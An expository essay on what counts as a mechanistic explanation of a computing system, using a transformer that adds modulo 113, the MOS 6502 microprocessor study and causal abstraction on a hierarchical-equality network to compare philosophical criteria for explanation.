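# What counts as a mechanistic explanation of a computing system

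## What a mechanistic explanation of a computing system has to do

A mechanistic explanation of a computing system explains what the system does by describing its parts, what each part does and how they are organised. Biologists explain the heart this way, and engineers explain clocks this way. Computing systems raise an unusual difficulty, because researchers can record everything that happens inside one and still be unable to explain it. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have therefore proposed criteria for distinguishing an explanation of how such a system works from a record of what it does.

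Much of the recent work concerns neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple steps, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sums. The results, called activations, are the next layer's input. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them until the outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. Most current language models are transformers, which are networks that read a sequence of symbols and use components called attention heads to move information from one position in the sequence to another.

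### Complete records without understanding

Anyone with a neural network's weights can compute its output for any input and inspect every activation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that this complete description does not help us much to understand the network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, yet nobody they know can say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already made the same complaint, and noted that researchers also know the learning rule and every training example.

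Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can also change any number in the network at any point, to any precision, and repeat the experiment exactly. They compare such a researcher to a physicist who could see and move every atom at will.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine writing out a large language model as one mathematical function. The formula would be complete but, in their view, useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. People who say they do not understand a network want to know which parts of the computation produce a given behaviour, and what would happen if those parts were different.

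People who ask how a trained network recognises cats also want an answer short enough to grasp. Lillicrap and Kording think that, so far at least, meaningful understanding requires compactness. Their example is tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but an unbeatable strategy of just three rules. They doubt that a network trained on a complicated part of the world has any such summary, and they recommend studying how networks learn instead. That is a reasonable research programme, but it doesn't answer the original question, because a training recipe explains where the network came from rather than how it recognises cats.

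### A small case: addition modulo 113

The terms are easier to define with a case where the short summary does exist. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. Given two whole numbers from 0 to 112, it has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs.

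With so few inputs, a lookup table can describe the correct behaviour in full by listing the output for each input. Each entry is one of 113 possible outputs and takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. The rule "add, then take the remainder" gives the same outputs and fits in a line.

The difference can be measured by description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed code. Few explanations fit perfectly, so the usual measure is a two-part code, which adds the bits for a hypothesis to the bits for whatever it leaves unexplained. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* writes this sum as L(H) + L(D|H), where H is the hypothesis and D the data. The minimum description length principle is to choose the hypothesis with the smallest sum. The three candidates below for the modulo-113 data are coded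 at eight bits per character, and % means "remainder after division by".

| Hypothesis | Bits for the hypothesis | Bits left unexplained | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: list every output | 0 | about 87,000 | about 87,000 |
| a+b | 24 | about 43,000 | about 43,000 |
| (a+b)%113 | 72 | 0 | 72 |

Plain addition is right for the 6,441 pairs whose sum is below 113. For the other 6,328 it gives an impossible answer, so the correct answers have to be listed at 6.8 bits each. Adding six characters to the rule makes the list unnecessary. The two-part code also works for a system that makes mistakes. If a network got ten pairs wrong, each correction would take about 20 bits, most of them to identify the pair. The full rule and its corrections would together take under 300 bits, still far fewer than plain addition and its list.

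All of this depends on fixing the code in advance. Otherwise, someone could invent a code in which a single character stands for the entire table, and the table would look as short as any rule.

The network's weights are a bad description of its behaviour because they take far more bits to write down than a table of its answers. The layer sizes that Nanda and colleagues report imply a little over 200,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up about seven million bits, roughly eighty times the length of the table.

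The example also shows why an explanation needs a stated explanandum, meaning the behaviour to be explained and the range of inputs the explanation covers. "It adds" summarises the outputs perfectly for pairs with a sum below 113, but it is wrong for about half of all 12,769 pairs.

### Same answers, different steps

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds by rotation. "Add, then take the remainder" is therefore a false account of how the network works, even though the rule is short, gives the right answers, and matches the network's output almost exactly.

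The network's method is like moving around a clock face with 113 positions. It places the number a on the face and adds b by turning further round. A full turn leads back to the start, so the remainder comes out without any division. The network first computes the sine and cosine of wₖa and of wₖb, where wₖ = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how far round the circle one step goes. Its middle layers use trigonometric identities to combine these into the sine and cosine of wₖ(a+b). For every candidate answer c, the last step then computes cos(wₖ(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct. With one value of k, the closest wrong answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. The network adds up the results for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so that the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere.

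David Marr's three levels of analysis (1982), which Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt, are a convenient way to separate these descriptions. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, here addition modulo 113. The algorithmic level covers the representations and the procedure, here positions on a circle and rotation. The implementation level covers how the procedure runs physically, here as matrix multiplications on a chip. Researchers already know almost everything about a neural network at the implementation level, but they usually don't know the algorithm.

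An explanation can therefore be faithful to a system in two ways. It has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the system. It has explanatory faithfulness, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it, if its intermediate values also closely match the network's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs. The remainder rule has behavioural faithfulness. The rotation account, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite as an example, comes close to having both.

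Interfering with the network can distinguish the two accounts even though their outputs agree. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. A neural network is already a causal model, with activations as the variables and weights supplying the rules. Intervening means setting a variable from outside, or replacing its rule, to see what changes downstream. Millière and Buckner, following the philosopher James Woodward, count X as a direct cause of Y when some possible intervention on X would change Y while every other variable stays fixed.

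When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies (values of k) in the rotation account, performance fell to chance, but it improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent. The remainder rule gives no reason to expect either result. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) later replicated the findings on the same task.

Explanatory faithfulness presupposes that a network has one set of internal steps for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption with an argument from the philosophy of science that it would be a miracle if an explanation predicted the activations at every layer and held up under intervention without describing something real. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, are not convinced that a network has a single true decomposition. Biologists treat a neuron's firing both as one step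 in a larger mechanism and as a mechanism in its own right, made of ion channels that open and close, and neither description is privileged. On this view, researchers should choose between decompositions by how well each supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

This disagreement can arise even for the modulo-113 network. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) mentions newer work claiming that networks trained on modular addition carry out a more abstract, approximate algorithm related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. Whether this corrects the rotation account or restates it in less detail depends on when two explanations count as the same. The miracle argument does not settle this, since both accounts could predict the activations well.

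### What "mechanistic" means in interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for mechanistic explanations of neural networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) divides the field's work into two phases: finding the smallest part of the network's computation responsible for a behaviour, and then working out the algorithm that part carries out. Researchers have no agreed test for success in either phase. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that they share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, report that researchers are only now shifting their attention from what they can observe inside a model to how those observations support an explanation. Without an agreed test, contradictory explanations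 can each look valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recall that this happened when two teams analysed the same algorithmic task.

The word "mechanistic" has several meanings, which makes it harder to say what a mechanistic explanation has to do. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who coined it around 2020 to set his work apart from methods that highlight the most important pixels in an image. Some later uses only indicate the research community an author belongs to. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms that explain all or part of the change from input to output, at the level of the network's intermediate representations. This excludes testing a network only by its inputs and outputs, as well as showing that an activation correlates with something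 in the input. In the broad technical sense, any research that describes a model's internals is mechanistic.

The broad sense does little to separate explanations from records, since a printout of all the activations would count as an explanation. The narrow sense is better, but it leaves open how much of the path from input to output an explanation must cover. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue "ABABA" with "B" by looking up what followed "A" earlier. This describes a causal mechanism, but some researchers want a complete causal path from input to output. For them the account is unfinished, because it omits how the model detects that the text is repeating and how it turns what it has looked up into a prediction.

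Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition with four conditions. A valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability has to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

"Model-level" means that the explanation concerns the network, not the larger software product around it. Explaining a chatbot's answer by reading the reasoning it wrote out beforehand fails this condition. "Ontic" means that the explanation refers to real entities. Their counter-example is a pen that falls off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation is causal but not ontic, because the aether does not exist.

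A causal-mechanistic explanation traces the steps from cause to effect without gaps. Correlations (such as the one between shark attacks and ice cream sales), statements of purpose ("the heart exists to pump blood") and appeals to a general law ("the rod expands because metals expand when heated") don't do this. The explanation must also be falsifiable, meaning that it yields testable predictions. The claim that a network has developed whatever internal features its task requires is not falsifiable, because no experiment could count against it.

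The lookup table for addition modulo 113 does well on falsifiability because anyone can check its 12,769 predictions, but it fails the causal-mechanistic condition because it has nothing between input and output. A full trace of the network's arithmetic is harder to exclude. It concerns the network, refers to real activations, leaves no gaps and makes exact predictions, so it appears to meet all four conditions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that every network has such a "straightforward explanation", which is even a formal proof that the network gives a certain output on a certain input. They reply that it is usually not a good explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. But then the four conditions are not enough to distinguish an explanation from a complete record, and concision is also needed. Their companion paper treats concision as one of several virtues for ranking explanations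 and measures it by description length. As they point out, shortness is not sufficient either, since compressing a file into a zip archive does not generally make it easier to understand.

### Three questions for every criterion

Several other criteria try to draw this line, and each is easiest to judge on a concrete system. Three questions make them comparable.

1. What must someone specify before the criterion can be applied? The explanandum is always needed. Description length also needs a code, and explanatory faithfulness needs a decision on how close a match counts as close. A criterion that looks objective may owe its verdict to one of these choices.

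2. Does a lookup table count as an explanation? For addition modulo 113 the table loses to the rule by a factor of more than a thousand. If the 12,769 outputs had been drawn at random, there would almost certainly be no description much shorter than the table. A criterion then has to treat the table as the best explanation available or imply that there is nothing to explain.

3. Does the verdict depend on who reads the explanation? Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that the best explanation is relative to the reader's concepts and to what the reader wants to do with it. The rotation account is short for someone who knows trigonometry and long for someone who has to learn it first. Lillicrap and Kording allow that a superhuman reader might understand networks that no human ever will. A bit count in a fixed code, by contrast, comes out the same for everyone.

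## A microprocessor whose wiring is fully known

People designed the microprocessor, and engineering students learn how it works, so researchers can use it to check a method of explanation against a known answer. Nobody had such an answer for the modulo-113 network until Nanda and colleagues worked out how it added.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience would show how the MOS 6502 works. The 6502 was the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari video game console. They recorded from the chip and damaged it, as neuroscientists do with brains.

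### The chip and the engineer's account of it

A group called Visual6502 had already stripped the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring. Their map shows how the chip's 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, are connected. A simulator based on the map produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, covering the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the recordings cover only the games starting up.

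Engineers explain the chip's operation as a cycle. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. If the instruction is an addition, the signals connect the arithmetic unit to the registers, which are small stores holding one byte each. The arithmetic unit adds the bytes, and the chip writes the sum to a register or to memory. A clock signal keeps the steps in order.

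The same kind of account is available one level down. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which is made of one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted their analyses to lead towards this layered description.

Layers make an adder much shorter to describe. A one-bit adder takes one binary digit from each number plus the carry from the previous column, and outputs a digit and a new carry. It has three inputs, so a table of everything it does has eight rows. In the simplest design, a chain of eight one-bit adders adds two bytes. A single table for adding two bytes and an incoming carry would need 2¹⁷ = 131,072 rows.

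### Neuroscience methods applied to the chip

Neuroscientists study brain damage to learn which behaviours depend on which regions. Jonas and Kording did this with single transistors, forcing each one permanently on and checking whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. For 1,565 transistors, the damage made no difference to any game, and for 1,560 it stopped all three. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for exactly one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

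The other analyses also gave orderly results. An algorithm that classifies brain cells by their connections divided the transistors around three registers into several types, some with recognisable functions such as inverting a signal, although the chip physically has only one type of transistor.

Neuroscientists also plot how strongly a neuron fires against some property of what an animal sees, and call the result a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor had just switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

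In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs showed almost no correlation, but a model that treated the transistors as independent predicted very poorly how many would switch on together. Transistor activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings. These rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about the flow of information.

Jonas and Kording then used the regional averages to estimate which region influences which. Their method, Granger causality, counts X as influencing Y if adding X's past to Y's own past improves predictions of Y. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, the register that collects the results of arithmetic. But it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

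Finally, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns matched the two phases of the clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. This was probably the most successful analysis, but they could recognise the clock only because they already knew the chip had one.

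Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods found real structure but fell well short of a satisfying understanding. More data would not have helped, since they already had all of it. They think better experiments would have helped, such as making the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation while they damaged it. The study is therefore a fair test of standard methods on complicated behaviour, but a weaker test of what they could achieve with well-chosen tasks. A brain also differs from a chip in many ways, but most of the differences they list, such as the randomness of neurons, should make the brain harder to analyse.

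### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

Each of the 186 transistors needed for only one game is a cause of that game's starting, or a difference-maker, by Woodward's interventionist standard. This result is the easiest to misread, because each transistor looks like a part dedicated to its game. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors implement simple functions that are not specific to any one game.

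An invented fault shows how both can be true. Suppose that forcing a certain transistor on stops the adder from passing a carry from the fourth binary column to the fifth. The chip then computes 8 + 8 as 0, because 1000 + 1000 needs that carry to make 10000, but it still computes 8 + 4 correctly as 12. If Donkey Kong's start-up code depends on a sum that needs the carry and the other two games' code does not, only Donkey Kong fails. Whether a fourth game starts depends on the sums in its code, so predicting the result requires knowing that the transistor passes a carry, not just that it is "the Donkey Kong transistor".

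Woodward holds that an explanation should let us work out what would happen if things were different. The lesion results do this for 10,530 cases, one for each combination of transistor and game. They do not cover a fourth game, or faults in any of the more than six million pairs of transistors. In effect the results are another lookup table, with interventions as the inputs. Researchers can establish thousands of causal facts by intervening on a system and still have only a record of what each intervention did.

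In *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, Weiskopf accepts that models become more explanatory as they answer a wider range of what-if questions. By this measure, the simulator does far better than the lesion results, because anyone can run it with any fault and any program. But it also does at least as well as the engineer's account, even though running it explains nothing to the user, so the range of questions answered can't be the only criterion.

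### Entities, activities and roles

The new mechanists, a group of philosophers of biology, ask for organised parts as well as causes. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the parts, and activities are what the parts do. The paper calls for specific verbs for activities, such as "bind" or "diffuse", because "cause" and "interact" are too general. If a mechanism runs from A to B to C, a complete description must also specify the activity that leads from A to B and the one that leads from B to C.

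For addition on the 6502, the starting condition could be an add instruction in memory and the finishing condition a sum in a register. The entities are the decoder, the registers and the adder, and their activities are decoding the instruction, holding the numbers and adding them. The Granger analysis produced arrows between regions of the chip but did not identify the activities that the arrows represent. It showed that the registers influence the accumulator, but not what they send or when.

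Machamer and colleagues define a function as the role that an entity or activity plays in a mechanism. The transistor in the invented example helps pass a carry, which contributes to addition and, through it, to running the game. "Needed by Donkey Kong" doesn't describe an activity, so it cannot be the transistor's function in this sense.

A lookup table from joystick movements to screen images fails this definition because it has no parts. The engineer's account also uses tables, describing each logic gate by a truth table that lists its output for every input. But the new mechanists accept that every explanation stops at components that a field treats as unproblematic, so a truth table is acceptable as the description of a part. An explanation of how the gate itself works has to describe its transistors.

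The definition, like Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions, does not exclude a complete trace. On the chip, such a trace has entities (transistors), an activity (switching) and no gaps.

### Which parts belong to the mechanism

A complete trace includes many transistors that have nothing to do with the behaviour being explained, so mechanists need a way to decide which parts belong to the mechanism. Craver, Glennan and Povich point out in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something. On this view the 6502 has one mechanism for adding two bytes and another for drawing a frame, but no mechanism apart from particular behaviours like these.

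In Craver's original test, called mutual manipulability, three conditions are together sufficient for a component to belong to a mechanism: the component is part of the whole, some change to its activity changes the whole's behaviour, and some change to the whole's behaviour changes the component's activity.

The lesions are evidence for the second condition because they show that 1,946 transistors make a difference to at least one game. To check the third condition, a researcher could load a different game and see whether a given transistor switches differently.

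The lesions provide little evidence about whether the remaining 1,565 transistors belong to the mechanism. Forcing a transistor on does nothing if it would have been on anyway, and a game may never use a given circuit while starting up. Craver's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a transistor can fail them and still belong to the mechanism.

Baumgartner, Gebharter and Casini object that the third condition cannot be met. Woodward's ideal interventions change one variable and affect another only through it, so the two variables must be distinct. But drawing a frame consists of transistors switching, so a change in the drawing cannot cause a change in the transistors, just as speaking a whole sentence cannot cause someone to speak its first half. In *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness*, Harinen agrees that the standard notion of an ideal intervention does not suit models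 that mix causal relations with part-whole relations.

Craver and colleagues accept that parts and wholes do not cause each other, and reinterpret the experiments. They describe the whole's behaviour as a process with an input and an output, and the components as steps in between. On the chip, a researcher can load a game and record a transistor's activity, or force the transistor on and watch the screen. Both experiments test ordinary causation between distinct events. The transistor belongs to the mechanism if it lies on a causal path from input to output, a relation they call causal betweenness.

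Schindler (2013) complains in *Mechanistic explanation* that mutual manipulability makes the relation between part and whole symmetrical, although explanation is not. Betweenness also helps with this complaint. It is not symmetrical, because the transistor lies between the game's input and output and not the other way round.

The repaired test correctly identifies the transistor in the carry example as part of the mechanism by which Donkey Kong starts. But all the other transistors along the causal path are part of it too, and the test doesn't show what any of them contributes.

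### Mapping a model onto the chip

Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, extend the mechanist view to scientific models with a rule known as model-to-mechanism mapping, or 3M. A model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The full rule, which Cao and Yamins (2021) quote in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, requires the model's variables to correspond to identifiable components, activities and organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables to correspond to causal relations among the components.

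The rule explains what is wrong with several of the chip analyses. A tuning curve relates a real transistor to a real pixel, but no direct causal relation in the chip matches the smooth dependence it shows. The six activity patterns are weighted mixtures of many transistors, not components of the chip. The engineer's account satisfies the rule because engineers can point to the patch of silicon that each module occupies.

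The complete wiring map also passes, and it corresponds to the mechanism in far more detail. If a model explains a mechanism by corresponding to it, a model that corresponds more fully might seem to explain more, which would make the wiring map the best explanation.

Mechanists reply that what needs explaining is a contrast, why P rather than P′, and that extra detail improves an explanation only when it makes a difference to that contrast. In a passage that Cao and Yamins quote, Craver and Kaplan describe the complete mechanism for P rather than P′ as the set of "all and only" the relevant factors. If the question is why the chip computes 8 + 8 as 16 rather than 0, the carry is relevant, but the exact arrangement of gates that produces it is not, because an adder with a different arrangement would give the same result. The arrangement becomes relevant if the question is why one transistor's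 failure stops the carry when its neighbour's does not.

Weiskopf distinguishes a model's grain, or level of detail, from its correctness. A coarse model that treats the adder as a single box can be entirely correct, but a model that leaves out a relevant part or includes one that does not exist is wrong at any grain. He criticises mechanists for using the word "sketch" both for models that lack detail and for models that omit relevant parts.

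The "all and only" rule excludes a full trace of the chip but allows a trimmed version. Removing the transistors whose failure never mattered leaves nearly 2,000, each relevant to whether some game starts. A reader could study these transistors and their connections for a long time without finding the adder. Engineers add the grouping by recognising that certain transistors together act as a gate, that certain gates act as an adder, and that the rest of the chip depends only on each group's inputs and outputs. This grouping fits the view of the new mechanists, who describe mechanisms in levels, with parts made of smaller parts, but the mapping rule does not require it.

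Cao and Yamins hold that an explanatory model must describe the mechanism and, as a separate condition, be intelligible, meaning that people can manipulate it in thought. The list of transistors arguably describes the mechanism, but people clearly cannot manipulate it in thought.

### Whether computational explanation is mechanistic

The engineer's account of the microprocessor is mostly about bits, sums and instructions, and hardly mentions silicon. *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* (Kaplan, 2011) treats computational explanation as a kind of mechanistic explanation. In Kaplan's view, computational models explain a phenomenon to the extent that they describe the mechanism responsible for it.

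Chirimuuta (2014) argues in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* that computational explanation is a distinct kind of explanation. Canonical neural computations are operations that recur across many brain circuits whose biological details differ, so an account of what the circuits have in common has to leave those details out. Ross (2014) argues similarly in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* that a mathematical model in neuroscience provides a minimal model explanation, which shows why most details of a system do not matter.

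Subtraction on the 6502 is a comparable case. The chip subtracts with its adder. This works because a byte has only 256 possible values and wraps round after the last, like the clock face with 113 positions, so subtracting 3 is the same as adding 253. For example, 5 − 3 becomes 5 + 253, which is 258 and wraps round to 2. The same arithmetic applies to any machine with eight-bit registers, whatever its circuits. A mechanist can accept this and still point out that arithmetic explains only why the method works. Someone has to examine the chip to learn that the 6502 uses it.

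Weiskopf objects to the demand for real components. Following Robert Cummins, he describes explanations that break a system's capacity into simpler capacities of the same system. For example, a child's ability to divide might consist of the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add, and we can explain it this way without locating a part of the child that multiplies. Craver answers that, without real components, such an analysis either redescribes the phenomenon or guesses how it might work. Weiskopf replies that evidence can confirm or refute an analysis even when nobody has located its steps in the system.

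He makes a related case for cognitive models such as ALCOVE, which assigns an object to a category by comparing it with remembered examples. The model has stages, and psychologists can test it, but its functional organisation may not match how the brain's parts are organised.

The chip partly supports Weiskopf's view. The 6502 has no multiplication circuit, so programmers write loops that shift and add. To multiply 6 by 5, the program adds 6 and 24. This correctly explains how the chip multiplies in terms of other things the whole chip can do, and someone could establish it without having seen the adder. But the steps are physically located in the instructions stored in memory and in an adder that the program uses repeatedly. Craver and colleagues explicitly allow one component to appear at several stages of a mechanism. The example shows that a correct explanation can come before the discovery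 of the parts, but it doesn't support Weiskopf's stronger claim that there need be no matching parts.

Gualtiero Piccinini tries to end the dispute by including abstraction in his definition of a computing mechanism. He defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate vehicles according to a rule that depends only on differences between their states. He calls the vehicles medium-independent because their material does not matter. In the 6502 they are high and low voltages, but mechanical relays could carry the same digits. A description in terms of bits and registers can then be both abstract and mechanistic, since the registers are real parts that hold the digits.

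The appeal to function also lets Piccinini respond to arguments that every physical system implements every computation. The chip's temperature changes as a program runs, but computing with its temperature is not one of the chip's functions.

Cao and Yamins keep the mapping rule and add two conditions. The first is that a model must be runnable, meaning it produces the behaviour in question when given new inputs of the kind the real system receives. A model of vision with a single unit for each brain area would almost certainly fail this condition.

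The second condition limits how loosely researchers may map a model onto a brain. Even two monkeys do not have matching neurons in the higher visual areas, so researchers predict each neuron's activity in one animal from a weighted sum of the activity of neurons in another. Cao and Yamins allow only this same kind of mapping between a model and a brain. This excludes an enormous network with a single hidden layer, which could reproduce the outputs of the visual system but not its successive stages.

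For the chip, these conditions favour an emulator, a program that imitates the 6502 one instruction at a time. An emulator simulates no transistors, but it runs the games, and its registers hold the same values as the chip's after each instruction. Causal abstraction provides an exact test of this kind of agreement by requiring a simpler causal model to give the same results as a detailed one under matching interventions.

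A complete lookup table does surprisingly well on the first condition. Cao and Yamins require new inputs in order to exclude models that merely describe existing data, but a complete table already contains every possible input. The table fails the second condition because it has no internal states to map.

Researchers must also choose which systems to compare before they can use the second condition to set a model's level of detail. Copies of the 6502 match transistor by transistor, so comparing them would require a transistor-level model. If the comparison includes every processor that runs the same machine code, only the registers and memory are sure to match.

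### From the chip to trained networks

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend studying complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. They think much explainable AI research is too narrow. One popular technique, LIME, shows which features of an input mattered for a particular classification but gives little idea of how the system will behave in new situations. They want researchers to break the system's behaviour into sub-functions (decomposition), assign each sub-function to a part (localisation) and build the system back up from the results (recomposition).

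CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the label as the important part of the image does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

The chip study is a reason to be careful with tuning curves, which describe what makes a neuron respond. Some transistors in the 6502 were tuned to pixel brightness but turned out not to be directly related to it. The CLIP finding is more convincing because it also explains an error that researchers can reproduce. The evidence would be stronger still if changing the neurons' activations made the error disappear.

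Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, in terms of entities and activities. The entities include neurons, layers and filters (small grids of weights). The activities include sliding the filters across an image, activating neurons and merging neighbouring outputs. The process starts with an image and ends with a probability for each category. Rabiza concedes that it may be unclear how such structures qualify as entities, and assumes that neurons are mathematical abstractions of hardware components.

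The assumption is harder to defend for a neuron than for a register. A register in the 6502 occupies a fixed patch of silicon, whereas a computer running a neural network can use the same circuits to compute one neuron after another. Piccinini's account reduces this problem, because a number in memory can be a vehicle wherever the computer stores it. But the account does not help researchers decide whether to treat single neurons, groups of neurons or patterns of activation as the parts.

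Engineers never had to decide what parts to look for in the 6502, because its designers had built it out of registers and adders. Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. Researchers who study a trained network have no designer's list of parts, so they have to propose an algorithm and then test whether the network carries it out.

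## A network that compares two pairs of objects

Causal abstraction is a theory for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. It treats both as causal models and defines when the algorithm is a correct simplification of the network. Its standard example is a psychological task that Premack introduced in 1983. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one. It is "no" for a diamond with a square and two smiling faces.

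Psychologists call this task hierarchical equality. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not succeeded. Trained neural networks can apply the relation correctly to new objects, although some psychologists had argued that the task requires symbols and that networks would never do this. The obvious algorithm is to compare the two objects in each pair and then compare the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the task to ask what it would mean for a network to have learned this algorithm.

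### A circuit and a network for the same task

The algorithm can be written as a circuit with four binary inputs, A₁ to A₄, and three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. The first gate compares A₁ with A₂ and outputs B₁. The second compares A₃ with A₄ and outputs B₂. The third compares B₁ with B₂ and outputs the answer C, where 1 means "yes".

Geiger, Harding and Icard also built a small neural network by hand for the task. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden layer computes differences:

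H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one of H₁ and H₂ is above zero, so their sum p is the size of the difference between the first pair of inputs. Likewise, the sum q of H₃ and H₄ is the size of the difference between the second pair. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit adds the first two of these, subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two, and applies ReLU. An output of zero means "yes" and a positive output means "no".

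| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Sum before the last ReLU | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |

If the two weights of 0.99 had plus signs instead of minus signs, the sum in the last row would be 1.98, and the network would wrongly output "no" whenever both pairs differ. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), on which this one is based, subtracts the same two terms.

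The network and the circuit give the same output for all 16 binary inputs, but a lookup table with 16 rows would too. To find out whether the network compares the pairs the way the circuit does, researchers have to match the network's parts with the circuit's and intervene on both.

### Matching the parts

An alignment map specifies which states of the network correspond to which values in the circuit. Here each Aᵢ corresponds to the input xᵢ. B₁ corresponds to H₁ and H₂ together, and is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ corresponds to H₃ and H₄ in the same way. C is 1 if the output is zero. The second hidden layer corresponds to nothing in the circuit.

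The map also translates interventions. Setting H₁ and H₂ to (1, 0) in the network, for example, corresponds to setting B₁ to 0 in the circuit. Let L be the detailed model and H the simpler one, let τ translate states of L into states of H, and let ω translate interventions. H is a causal abstraction of L under this map if, for every intervention i that the map covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Run(Lᵢ) is the complete set of values that L takes when it runs with intervention i. The equation means that intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention and running the circuit with it. If each variable in H corresponds to its own group of variables in L, and the groups don't overlap, H is a constructive abstraction of L.

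Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such alignment amounts to three operations. The first drops variables, in this case the second hidden layer. The second merges variables, so H₁ and H₂ become one variable and H₃ and H₄ become another. The third merges values. The pair (H₁, H₂) can be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the circuit treats the last two as the same value, "different". Together, these operations turn the network's thirteen variables into the circuit's seven.

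Engineers grouped the transistors of the 6502 into gates and adders in much the same way, and the equation gives an exact test of whether such a grouping is correct. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that people usually shorten a causal explanation by mentioning only the most immediate causes. Researchers who can intervene anywhere in a network can instead shorten the explanation using causal abstraction.

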